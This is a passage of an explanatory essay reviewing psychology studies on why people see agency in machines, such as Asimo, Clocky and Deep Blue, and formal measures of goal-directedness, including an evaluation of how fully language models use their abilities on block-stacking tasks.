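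The questions also overlap. The first question on the agency-related scale, "How smart does this MT system (TransLingo) seem?", is about intelligence. One of the intelligence questions is about quality, namely whether the tool can provide a useful and accurate translation. Some of each correlation must come from asking participants nearly the same thing twice. None of the questions is about whether the tool wants anything.

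The study also didn't vary whether the tool outperformed the participants. The researchers had excluded the two respondents whose answers indicated that they knew Chinese, so every version of the tool appeared to do something that hardly any participant could do.

Other studies cited in the translation paper varied how well a machine performed. Koda and Maes found that the perceived intelligence of a poker-playing program depended more on how well it played than on its face, and Zieger and colleagues found that people thought an in-car assistant was more intelligent when it was more reliable. There is therefore fairly good evidence that better performance makes a machine seem more intelligent, but much less evidence that seeming intelligent makes it seem to have aims.

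### Goals without better results

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described a machine's goals and feelings differently to different people while keeping its work the same. Across four experiments, 2,702 participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

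One description presented Corion as autonomous. It could turn itself on, acted independently, and had recently decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat. In the other, it could do none of this and stayed off until someone turned it on. Another pair of descriptions varied sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze blew through the room, and the other felt nothing. Everyone then read the same account of Corion's working day, which went well until the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime.

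The first experiment varied only Corion's autonomy. Participants rated the autonomous version 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other version 12, which is unsurprising because they had just learned that the autonomous version chose its own goals. They also rated the autonomous version about 30 points higher for sentience, although the description hadn't mentioned feelings. The second experiment varied only sentience, and participants rated the sentient version about 37 points higher for autonomy. These results suggest that when people learn that a machine has one mental trait, they infer that it has others.

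The last two experiments tested all four combinations of autonomy and sentience. The final one had 1,451 participants. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers the descriptions of autonomy and sentience each explained, after setting aside the variation due to the other.

| What participants rated | Described autonomy | Described sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 62% | 4% |
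| Corion's sentience | 2% | 62% |
| Corion's mind in general | 11% | 49% |
| Harmfulness of AI | 0.3% | no reliable effect |

Once participants had information about both capacities, what they knew about one had very little effect on how they judged the other. An experimenter who wants to measure how much agency people attribute to a machine should therefore tell them explicitly what it can and can't feel, because otherwise they will guess.

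Sentience seems to matter more than autonomy for whether people see a mind, partly because the questions about mind covered both thinking and feeling. Participants who had read that Corion enjoys a breeze could hardly deny that it has feelings. The first row is the relevant one for agency attribution, and in that row the description of Corion's goals and independence made far more difference than the description of its feelings.

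This supports the intention account, because Corion's abilities at work were the same whether or not it set its own goals. But it shows only what people infer from a description. Pauketat and colleagues told participants that Corion had goals, whereas someone watching a real machine has to judge from its behavior whether it has any. Turning itself on could also be read as a competence, since the autonomous Corion can do it and the other can't.

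People who read about an autonomous machine became slightly more worried that AI in general would do harm, though the harm in Corion's story was the same for all readers. This bears on the harm account in an unexpected way, because people inferred harm from agency rather than agency from harm. A correlation between seeing agency in machines and expecting harm from them could therefore arise in either direction.

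Kshirsagar and colleagues varied how well a machine did against its human opponent but not its goal, while Pauketat and colleagues varied goals but not performance. Neither experiment can therefore show which has the larger effect or whether the effect of one depends on the other. A single experiment could easily vary both. In some rounds, a robot arm could look for its block and go back for it after dropping it. In others, it could repeat one fixed movement regardless of where the block was, with the experimenter arranging the blocks and bins so that it still scored. Each kind of arm would finish far ahead of the participant in half of its rounds and far behind in the rest. If people see agency in what outperforms them, they should see more of it in the fixed-movement arm when it wins than in the block-seeking arm when it loses.

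### Trust in the agent's performance

Seeing a machine as an agent may also affect how well people think it performs. In Frazier and colleagues' study of a polite and a rude robot, the 122 participants tended to trust the robot's performance more when they saw more agency in it (a correlation of 0.34), and also its morals (0.24).

But the researchers had varied only the robot's politeness, which raised both perceived agency and trust. That would make the two correlate even if neither affected the other. Given the sizes of those effects, politeness alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of the observed correlation of 0.34 must come from differences between people who had watched the same kind of behaviour. Some may have trusted the robot because they saw it as an agent, while others may give high ratings to everything.

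In the translation study, agency attribution predicted trust in the tool's performance even more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.671. But the two scales overlapped so much that they barely passed a standard test of whether they measured different things. An experiment by Waytz and colleagues, which the translation paper also cites, provides better evidence. They found that people trusted a self-driving car with humanlike features more than the same kind of car without them. Because the experimenters controlled the features, trust can't have caused them. But the features may have increased trust by making the car seem friendly or well designed rather than by making it seem to have aims.

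The performance account predicts that people who think a machine performs well will see more agency in it. If perceived agency does raise trust in a machine's performance, it could produce the same correlation, which would then be weaker evidence for the account. Frazier's participants judged how reliable and competent the robot was from only a short video of its manners.

People can even forgive a machine's poor performance for reasons unrelated to skill. Frazier and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and Miller (2004) in which participants worked in a flight simulator with a computer that was either patient or impatient and prone to interrupt. Good manners could make up for low reliability in earning participants' trust.

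## Machines that malfunction or surprise

Many people treat a computer crash as if the computer had done it on purpose. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79 per cent of people scolded their computers for not doing what they wanted and 73 per cent cursed them. A computer that keeps crashing performs worse than one that works, so on the performance account people should see less agency in it. Cases like this best support the unpredictability account, because the machine performs badly and still seems to have a mind.

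The account depends on effectance motivation, an idea that *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces to the psychologist Robert White (1959). Few people know how their computer works, but everyone knows a lot about wanting things and being stubborn, so they use that knowledge when the computer does something baffling.

If this reasoning is right, people should see more mind in a machine that is harder to predict. They should also see more mind in the *same* machine when they have more reason to predict it, which none of the other accounts implies.

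### Crashes and gadgets

Waytz and colleagues began by asking two groups of students how often their computers gave them trouble. The 49 students in the first group also rated how far the computer seemed to have a mind of its own, and those who reported more trouble tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.52). The 63 students in the second group rated how far it behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, and the correlation with trouble was 0.34.

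The harm account explains these correlations just as well, since a crash can destroy an evening's work. Waytz and colleagues also point out that people whose computers often fail may have owned them longer or know less about them.

In their next study, an experiment, they gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets, such as Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read a predictable description, in which the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed snooze. Others read only that Clocky would do one or the other. Everyone read the predictable description for half of the gadgets and the unpredictable one for the rest, then rated each gadget from 1 to 7. On average, the unpredictable descriptions raised ratings of mind from 1.69 to 2.02 but lowered ratings of efficiency from 4.11 to 3.34.

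This result doesn't fit the performance account well, because participants saw more mind in the gadgets they thought worked less well. The effect is small, though, and both averages for mind are near the bottom of the scale. Waytz and colleagues had told participants to answer literally, so most presumably didn't believe that a gadget such as an alarm clock has free will.

The descriptions of Clocky also differed in who controlled it. One Clocky does what its owner programs it to do, while the other seems to choose for itself, so the intention account can explain the difference too. Waytz and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people attributed more agency to moving marbles that they couldn't control. Two more descriptions of Clocky would separate control from predictability. In one, the owner can't program the clock but knows that it always jumps. In the other, a small spinning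 wheel inside the clock determines what it does, so nobody can predict its behavior but everybody knows why it is unpredictable.

To check whether unpredictability just reminds people of human beings, Waytz and colleagues asked another 39 people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement.

### A museum robot and a brain scanner

In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask Asimo, a humanoid robot, ten yes-or-no questions. The answers had nothing to do with the questions. For some visitors Asimo gave five yeses and five noes in random order, and for others it gave eight of one answer and two of the other. Nobody controlled the robot in any condition, so this experiment avoids the problem with Clocky.

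| Asimo's answers | Predictability (1–5) | Mind (1–5) | Efficiency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half yes, half no | 2.42 | 1.87 | 2.89 |
| Mostly yes | 2.88 | 1.57 | 3.29 |
| Mostly no | 3.79 | 1.26 | 2.84 |

The robots that visitors rated as less predictable got higher ratings of mind. The differences in efficiency were small enough to be chance, so it's unlikely that visitors saw more mind in the first robot because they thought it worked better or worse.

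The second and third rows show why an experimenter has to ask people how predictable a machine seems. Someone who always guessed the more common answer would have been right eight times out of ten with either robot, yet visitors found the one that mostly said no much more predictable. Waytz and colleagues suggest that "no" may more often have been a sensible answer to visitors' questions. If so, that robot also seemed more accurate, and the experiment didn't vary predictability alone. Visitors didn't see reliably more or less mind in the robot that mostly said yes than in the fifty-fifty one.

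People who say that a gadget has a mind of its own may only be using a figure of speech. To test this, Waytz and colleagues scanned 23 volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to track brain activity. Before the scan, the volunteers studied 32 gadgets until they could say without a mistake which were unpredictable. In the scanner, they rated how much each one had "a mind of its own". They gave unpredictable gadgets an average of 2.73 out of 5 and predictable ones 1.58.

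Only one area, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, was reliably more active for the unpredictable gadgets. Many studies connect this region, low behind the forehead, with thinking about other people's minds. The area's activity also rose and fell with activity in several other regions involved in thinking about people. Waytz and colleagues found no extra activity in the areas that usually respond to lifelike movement or unpredictable events. They concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget may be more than a metaphor.

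This is suggestive, but the same area also responds to rewards and prediction errors, so we can't be certain from its activity what a volunteer was thinking. Although the study was about unpredictability, prediction errors are a less likely explanation because the volunteers only remembered descriptions of gadgets and never saw one do anything unexpected.

### When it pays to predict

Waytz and colleagues tested the second prediction by changing the observer's motives while keeping the machine the same. They showed 63 people six short films in which a robot called R1 did things like clear a table or try to turn on a broken vacuum cleaner. Each film stopped before the end, and a caption gave two ways it might finish. Some participants had to predict which would happen and earned a dollar for each correct answer. The rest just read the captions. Everyone rated R1 before seeing the endings,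 so nobody knew whether it had succeeded.

Participants who were betting on the behaviour of the robot, R1, gave it an average of 2.20 out of 7 for mind, while the other participants gave it 1.65. R1 performed identically for both groups, so its performance can't explain the gap, nor can harm or unpredictability. But the paid participants also rated R1 a little higher on traits like strength and efficiency, and the data don't show that the increase for mind was larger. The money may have made them more enthusiastic about the robot in general. Or perhaps having to guess what R1 would do next made them look more closely at what it was trying to do, in which case they were responding to evidence of a goal that the others overlooked.

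*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* supports this last possibility. In one experiment, 77 Americans imagined working for a government agency dealing with an enemy country. Some had to predict the country's actions, and others had to make friends with it. They ranked six mental capacities from 1 (most useful for the task) to 6. Goals, plans and doing things on purpose had an average rank of 2.40 in the prediction group and 3.01 in the friendship group. The friendship group gave more weight to feelings. The wish to predict seems to direct attention to the capacities that matter for attributing agency. However, the participants judged which capacities were worth knowing about, not whether the country had them. Countries are also run by people, so the result may not apply to machines.

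If people see minds in machines in order to understand them, doing so should make the machines seem easier to understand. In a final study by Waytz and colleagues, 42 people watched films of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They described two of these as if they had human minds and the other two as a strict behaviourist would. They felt somewhat better able to understand and predict the two they had described as having human minds, but the study did not test whether their predictions were more accurate.

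### Robots that make mistakes

Most of these participants read about unpredictable machines or watched short films. *To Err Is Robot* (Mirnig et al., 2017) tested a faulty robot in person. A small humanoid robot asked participants questions and then gave them Lego building tasks, and for some participants the researchers had programmed it to make mistakes. Participants liked the faulty robot more than the flawless one, but the researchers found no significant difference in how humanlike or intelligent the two seemed.

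If unpredictability always made people see more mind, we might expect that the faulty robot would have seemed more humanlike. A supporter of the account could reply that many faults are easy to explain. Someone who hears a robot repeat the same sentence assumes that the program is stuck and has no need to wonder what the robot wants. The experiment also found no difference in perceived intelligence, which counts against the assumption that errors always make a machine seem stupid, though an experiment can easily miss a modest effect.

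How much people like a machine is a poor guide to whether they see agency in it. Participants liked Mirnig's robot more when it made mistakes, but they did not reliably rate it as more humanlike. In the studies by Waytz and colleagues, unpredictability raised ratings of mind for both the gadgets and Asimo, although it made the gadgets less attractive and had no detectable effect on how much visitors liked Asimo.

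### Kasparov and the stray move

A popular story about the 1997 rematch fits the unpredictability account well, but it tends to merge two games. In the story, Kasparov mistakes a faulty move by Deep Blue for deep thought and is so shaken that he loses the match. The move blamed on the fault came near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won. He began to suspect human help after the second game, in which Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and strengthened its control of the position instead. He resigned that game, and analysts soon argued that he could have saved it.

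Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, explained the first move to Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). He said that the program had failed to settle on a move and had fallen back on a random one. According to Silver, Kasparov's camp had looked for a reason and decided that the machine must have seen, many moves ahead, that the more natural move would lose.

Campbell was in a position to know about the fault, although he was speaking some fifteen years later. Kasparov's team also quite plausibly overestimated how far ahead the machine could calculate. But everyone already knew that chess computers calculate, so Kasparov could credit Deep Blue with deeper calculation and still regard it as a mechanism. The claim that the stray move contributed to his later defeat is the weakest part of the account, because Deep Blue's strong play in the second game would have worried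 anyone.

Reputation probably mattered as much as surprise. If a beginner had played the same pointless rook move, Kasparov would have called it a blunder and thought no more about it. An experimenter could test this by showing club players the move in its position, telling half that it came from a program that had beaten the world champion and half that it came from a program for children. The move would be equally strange to both groups. If only the first group looked for a plan behind it, surprise alone would not be enough to make people see a plan.

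### Is agency just failed prediction?

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, goes further than the psychologists. It proposes that in many cases agency *is* the observer's inability to explain and predict what something does. On this view, a being that could predict us perfectly would see us all as automatons. When a program misbehaves, its user feels that a hostile intelligence is working against her, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug. A nurse told the post's writer that staff learn to think of difficult patients as something like an algorithm that needs debugging, to avoid getting upset with them.

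The obvious reply is that dice and coins are unpredictable and hardly anyone thinks they are agents. The post anticipates this by distinguishing randomness from the failure to make any useful prediction. We can put the difference in numbers by measuring surprise in bits:

surprise at an event = −log₂(probability the observer gave it)

Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives each side a probability of 0.5, so she expects 1 bit of surprise per toss and gets it. If she thinks her printer will jam 2 per cent of the time, she expects an average of 0.14 bits of surprise per job. If it jams half the time, she gets about 2.8 bits, because her model of the printer is wrong. On this version of the argument, people see agency when they are much more surprised than they expected to be.

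Asimo's answers in the museum experiment were random, but the visitors didn't know that. An easy test would be to tell half of the visitors that the robot chose its answers at random. Those visitors should no longer see extra mind in it.

Another reply is that a predictable player still acts. One commenter on the post had become good at Super Smash Bros. Brawl, a fighting game, and found that his friends reacted to each situation the same way every time, until playing them felt like playing the computer. The best player in his state then beat him and told him that *he* played like a robot. Another commenter objected that these players seemed mechanical because they were predictably *wrong*, and that an expert who could follow someone's thinking and approved of it wouldn't call that person a robot. This commenter had also written a simulated robot that hunts for specks of food, and was happy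 to call it an agent of a limited kind even though they knew exactly how it worked.

This is a good objection to the claim that agency is nothing but failed prediction. It is a weaker objection to the psychological claim that failed prediction makes people more inclined to see agency. The example of the Brawl players doesn't settle the psychological claim either, because each player was both easier to predict than his opponent and worse at the game.

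An observer can also predict that a capable agent will succeed without being able to predict how. A commenter suggested that AlphaGo, the Go program, seems intelligent even to its programmers while they are playing against it, because they are unsure of its individual moves and the moves work. Suppose a novice gives a strong program a 99 per cent chance of winning, and before each of its moves thinks eight replies equally likely. Over 40 moves, the program's choices surprise him by a total of 120 bits, while its victory surprises him by only about 0.01 bits. The post's account would need to specify which kind of prediction has to fail for something to seem like an agent. Here, near-certainty about the result seems to help make the program look like an agent. Yudkowsky similarly required both success and surprise before he had to see an intelligence.

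The same issue comes up in the thread's argument about tornadoes. The post says that a tornado may seem to come after you on purpose if you keep failing to predict its path. A commenter replied that a tornado that really did follow you wherever you ran would be evidence of purpose, because something would have to be steering it. By then its path would be quite predictable, since it would lead to you. The poster answered that your running might disturb the air and pull the tornado along, so you would see a purpose that wasn't there. That may be so, but the poster is then conceding that the pursuit is what made the tornado look like an agent.

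The surprise can also be pleasant. Another commenter told the text editor Emacs to replace "blue" with "red" and was delighted to find that it had also changed "Blue" to "Red" and "BLUE" to "RED". This gave the commenter the same feeling of agency as a bug. The harm account can't explain that, but the performance and intention accounts can, because Emacs had done the job well and seemed to understand what the user wanted.

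### Keeping superiority apart from surprise

More skilled opponents tend to be less predictable, as a commenter who plays Go against the program GnuGo has noticed. With a large enough head start, the commenter wins and can sense where the program's play is going. In an even game, the commenter ties at best, and the program seems much less predictable.

A sorting race would be easier to control than a board game, because a robot arm can move in a different order without changing its score. Suppose the arm always sorts 20 blocks in two minutes. For half the participants it works along the row from left to right, and for the other half it takes the blocks in an irregular order. Each participant is also randomly assigned either an easy version of the task, so that they beat the arm, or a hard version, so that they lose.

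Several other things have to stay the same. Both versions of the arm should go back for any block they drop, so that the evidence of a goal is equal. The screen should show the likely final scores early, so that neither result surprises participants. Participants should get the same payment whether they win or lose. Otherwise, the harm account could explain the effect of losing. Nobody should earn money for predicting the arm, since the films of R1 suggest that this alone can raise ratings of mind. No participant should be able to program the arm or choose its next block.

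The arm's appearance should stay the same too. In *Seeing Minds in Others*, Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016) had 160 people rate faces that changed gradually from a mechanical robot to a humanoid one and then to a human. Ratings of mind barely changed between the two robots but rose once human features appeared. Swapping one plain robot for another might therefore have little effect, while adding a partly human face could outweigh the effects of winning and surprise.

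Before each of the arm's movements, participants would point to the block they expected it to take. This would show whether the irregular arm was harder to predict. Afterwards they would rate how much the arm seemed to act on aims of its own. Under the performance account, people who lost should give higher ratings whichever order the arm used, while under the unpredictability account, the irregular arm should get higher ratings whoever won. If only those who lost to the irregular arm gave higher ratings, people would be responding to the combination of the arm's success and its unpredictability.

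## Formal measures that separate success from goal-directedness

Computer scientists have proposed formulas that would let an experimenter measure whether two machines differ in goal-directedness, in success or in both. Some measure how much a system achieves, and others measure how well a goal predicts what it does. For example, a robot arm that goes back for a dropped block looks more purposeful than one that repeats a fixed movement, but without a formula the experimenter has only her own impression of how far they differ. The formulas describe the system and not the people watching it, so they can't show what makes observers see agency.

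### Counting the outcomes that would have been as good

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how much a system achieves. A researcher ranks all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences and counts those that are at least as good as the one it reached:

optimisation power in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

A system has 10 bits of optimisation power if only one in 1,024 outcomes is at least as good as the one it reached, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post, gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good, so the system has 2 bits. The number of bits also measures how surprising it would be to do so well by chance.

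Optimisation power is an absolute measure, whereas the performance account compares the machine with the observer. Yudkowsky noticed that people give little credit for a solution that is obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard, because they measure from what they could do without effort. An experimenter could allow for this by subtracting the observer's own score from the machine's. If a participant's result was in the top 1 in 64 (6 bits) and a robot's was in the top 1 in 1,024 (10 bits), the robot would be 4 bits ahead.

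The measure has odd consequences. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account then has more optimisation power than Einstein. They also imagined an AI whose only aim is that a certain coin doesn't land heads. It can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure it's gone. On the intention account, such persistence is strong evidence of agency, but only the result affects the score.

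Another commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, and in the second, the bits must make a nice song. Only two outputs solve the first task, all ones and all zeros, so success scores almost ten million bits, more than success at the song does. Yet a few lines of code can produce either output. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see the shortcut at once. Someone who had to try outputs at random would find a nice song sooner.

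The formula also uses only the order of the outcomes. The second best of three gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries weighting outcomes by how good they are, but then adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push the score towards zero.

### Agents and devices

A system can reach an unlikely outcome without aiming at it. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always comes up heads. We could say the coin wants to come up heads, but we would predict its behaviour just as well by saying that it always does. He thought the intentional stance is justified only when it improves our predictions enough to outweigh the extra assumptions it requires, and when no better mechanical description is available.

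Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They put a triangle in a small grid of corridors with four coloured balloons. Their goal-based model says that the triangle wants one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. Their mechanical model says that it reacts to the square in front of it and to its own last move, by a rule such as "at a wall, turn right". If agents and devices are equally common beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

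P(agent | path) = P(path | goal-based model) ÷ [P(path | goal-based model) + P(path | mechanical model)]

The goal-based model can explain a path even when it includes mistakes. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the triangle makes ten moves, and each time exactly one of the four directions is the best way to the red balloon. It takes that direction eight times. If it wants the red balloon and errs a fifth of the time, with errors split evenly among the other three directions, the path has a probability of 0.8⁸ × (0.2 ÷ 3)², or about 0.00075. If it moves at random, the probability is 0.25¹⁰, or about 0.00000095. The path is almost 800 times more probable under the goal-based model, whether or not the triangle ever gets to the balloon.

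Orseau and colleagues averaged over all four balloons, many error rates and a vast number of mechanical rules. For one path, they also allowed for a change of goal partway through.

| What the triangle did | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Nearly 100% |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | Nearly 100% |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course for the green one | Nearly 100% |
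| Turned whenever it met a wall | Nearly 0% |
| Ran in circles | Nearly 0% |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 8% |

The odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to 1 for the direct path and about 98,000 to 1 for the slow one. The slow triangle performed worse, but its longer path probably contained more steps that a merely reactive thing would have been unlikely to take. The result for the triangle that changed course depends on the assumptions, because the mechanical model predicted that path better than the goal-based model when the latter didn't allow a change of goal.

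The calculation also includes something like the unpredictability account, because a goal looks more useful when the mechanical model does badly. Orseau and colleagues contrast a thermostat with the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves. Describing the thermostat as wanting a certain temperature is about as simple as describing it as switching on below that temperature. A mechanical description of the AlphaGo network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

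Orseau and colleagues didn't compare their results with human judgements, though they thought somebody should. People may well judge random behaviour differently from the formula, which rates it as more likely to come from a device than from an agent. Museum visitors saw slightly more mind in the robot Asimo when it gave an even mix of random answers than when it mostly said no.

### Predicting choices from a goal

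MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice instead of with a mechanical rule. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. It scores how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it pursues a particular goal:

goal-directedness = max over β of the average of Σ [log₂ P(choice | goal, β) − log₂(1 ÷ number of options)]

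The sum runs over all the choices the system makes, and the average is over how it actually behaves. For a single choice, the goal-based prediction is:

P(option | goal, β) = exp(β × expected payoff of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × expected payoff) over all options

This is the softmax rule from the maze experiments, with β equal to 1/τ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues use it because it is the most random way to achieve a given average payoff. They therefore assume as little as possible about the system beyond its goal and competence. The researcher picks the β that best predicts the system's behavior, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score.

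MacDermott and colleagues' first example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The goal-based model predicts its choices 0.28 bits better than chance, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always goes to the cheese. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.) A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. They mention that one could make its score negative. A system that can't affect the payoff at all scores zero.

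Goal-directedness scores also depend on how difficult the task is. In one experiment, a program crossed a small grid beside a cliff while gusts of wind sometimes blew it off course. It always made the best move, but its goal-directedness score fell from 37.8 when one square counted as the goal to 18.9 when four did. More routes lead to a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. When the researchers searched for the goal that best predicted the moves, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were the only goal squares.

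Mistakes can lower the score a lot. A program that made a tenth of its moves at random scored only 2.4 towards the actual goal, although it scored 26.1 towards the best-fitting one. The cliff may be partly responsible. The best β is the one that gives the model the same average payoff as the program, and a few falls can lower that payoff to what a program would get if it moved with little regard for the goal.

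### Two systems and their levers

Success and goal-directedness can diverge widely, as in this made-up example of two systems that each choose between two levers. System A has one lever that works 30 per cent of the time and another that never works. It picks the first lever 90 per cent of the time, so it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 per cent of trials. System B has two levers that each work 80 per cent of the time. It picks between them at random and succeeds in 80 per cent of trials.

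Count each payout as 1 and use payouts as the goal. For System A, the goal-based model predicts:

P(useful lever) = exp(0.3β) ÷ [exp(0.3β) + 1]

With β at about 7.3 this equals 0.9, which matches what System A does. The average log-probability of its choices is then:

0.9 × log₂0.9 + 0.1 × log₂0.1 = −0.137 − 0.332 = −0.469

Random choice between two levers gives log₂0.5 = −1. Goal-directedness is the difference:

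−0.469 − (−1) ≈ 0.53 bits per choice

For System B, the goal-based model predicts:

P(left lever) = exp(0.8β) ÷ [exp(0.8β) + exp(0.8β)] = 0.5

Both levers give the same reward, so β makes no difference. Knowing the goal doesn't help us predict which lever System B will pick, so its score is −1 − (−1) = 0.

We can also calculate each system's average optimisation power. A failure scores 0 bits, because every possible outcome is at least as good. The score for a success depends on the baseline. If we simply count the two possible outcomes, a payout scores 1 bit for either system. If we compare it with random pulls on the same levers, a payout scores 2.74 bits for System A, which would get one by chance only 15 per cent of the time, and 0.32 bits for System B.

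| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 27% | 80% |
| Optimisation power, counting two outcomes | 0.27 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Optimisation power, compared with random pulls | 0.74 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Goal-directedness | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

System B performs better in the ordinary sense, but depending on the baseline, it can have less optimisation power than the other system. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that choosing the right baseline was practically the whole problem, since getting a taco takes little effort in Berkeley and a lot in a desert.

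The 0.53 bits could be misleading if System A's useful lever never moved. Suppose it was always on the left, and a jammed machine pulled left every time. Assuming that the machine's goal was to get payouts would predict every pull, so the machine would score a full bit. Orseau's comparison would reveal the problem, because the mechanical rule "pull left" predicts the behaviour just as well. With MacDermott's measure, the researcher should move the useful lever at random and let the system see its position. The jammed machine would then choose correctly only half the time and score zero, while a system that tracked the useful lever would keep its score.

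These two systems would make a good test of what people respond to. Viewers would see which levers could pay, watch a few dozen pulls and rate how much each system acts on its own goals. They should see more agency in System B if success matters more to them, and in System A if goal pursuit does, even though System A fails almost three times out of four.

### What the system could have done

A low score on MacDermott's measure can mean that a system doesn't pursue the goal or that it isn't good at pursuing it. Tom Everitt, who had worked on that measure, tried to separate the two with a new one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the willingness to use one's abilities towards a given goal:

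goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the system's abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the system does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

Suppose System C uses the same levers as System A but sees them so badly that it identifies the useful one only 60 per cent of the time. It picks the useful lever as often as it can and succeeds in 18 per cent of trials. MacDermott's measure gives it 0.03 bits, hardly more than it gives a system that chooses at random. Everitt's measure gives it (0.18 − 0.15) ÷ (0.18 − 0.15) = 1. If System A can always see which lever is useful, Everitt's measure gives it (0.27 − 0.15) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.8, because it sometimes picks the wrong one anyway. System B has no score on this measure because its abilities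 make no difference to its results, so the formula divides zero by zero.

To apply the formula to language models, Everitt and colleagues needed tasks that they could break into parts. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, typically off by 10 per cent of the block's height. In a separate test, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured every block as carefully as in that test and stacked the two that seemed tallest.

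In other tasks, the model had to arrange up to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it only had to name the arrangement, and sometimes it had to build the towers while the simulation occasionally replaced its action with a random one or showed the model an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The hardest version combined all of this with noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so their results may not hold for later models. Most models performed worse than their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to their full abilities, but even they seemed to fall a little short when they had to gather information.

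The models' most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the heights were part of a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres for two of them. Measurements were typically off by about a centimetre, so these readings couldn't show which block was taller. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking any.

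Models' goal-directedness scores did not always match their success. No model built the two towers perfectly when the simulation interfered, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their results on the separate parts predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement on its own, yet did no better than the others when building was part of the larger task.

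The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did much worse than its abilities allowed.

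This is good evidence that a language model's results and its use of its abilities can differ, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. It's less certain that the gap reflects a lack of motivation, because a model might be good at each part of a task but bad at seeing how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general plan, although all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also checked that the fall in measuring accuracy wasn't just an effect of longer conversations. Some weaker models had the opposite problem and kept repeating the same measurement, which could be mistaken for persistence.

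Everitt's formula compares a system's performance with its own abilities, while the performance account compares it with the observer's. A powerful model could outperform a person while using half its ability, and a weak one could lose to her while doing its best. An experimenter could show people how well each model does on the separate parts of a task, then show them both models doing the whole task. People can take a system's abilities into account, as Dixon-Luinenburg did when she predicted her brother's behaviour from his goals and limitations.

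*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also starts from the concern that an agent may fail for lack of ability. The researchers first measure the agent's abilities with standard tests. They then change its surroundings in controlled ways and add tasks with several goals, to see whether its apparent pursuit of a goal carries over. A system that has learned only one route should do badly after such changes, even if it looked purposeful before.

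### The goal is a guess

Each of these measures requires a goal or a list of possible goals. Orseau and colleagues considered only the four balloons, and Everitt and colleagues scored each model only on the goal in its instructions. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers or finish promptly, and this conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Dixon-Luinenburg's roommate had a similar conflict when she left the dishes alone and managed to avoid the kitchen.

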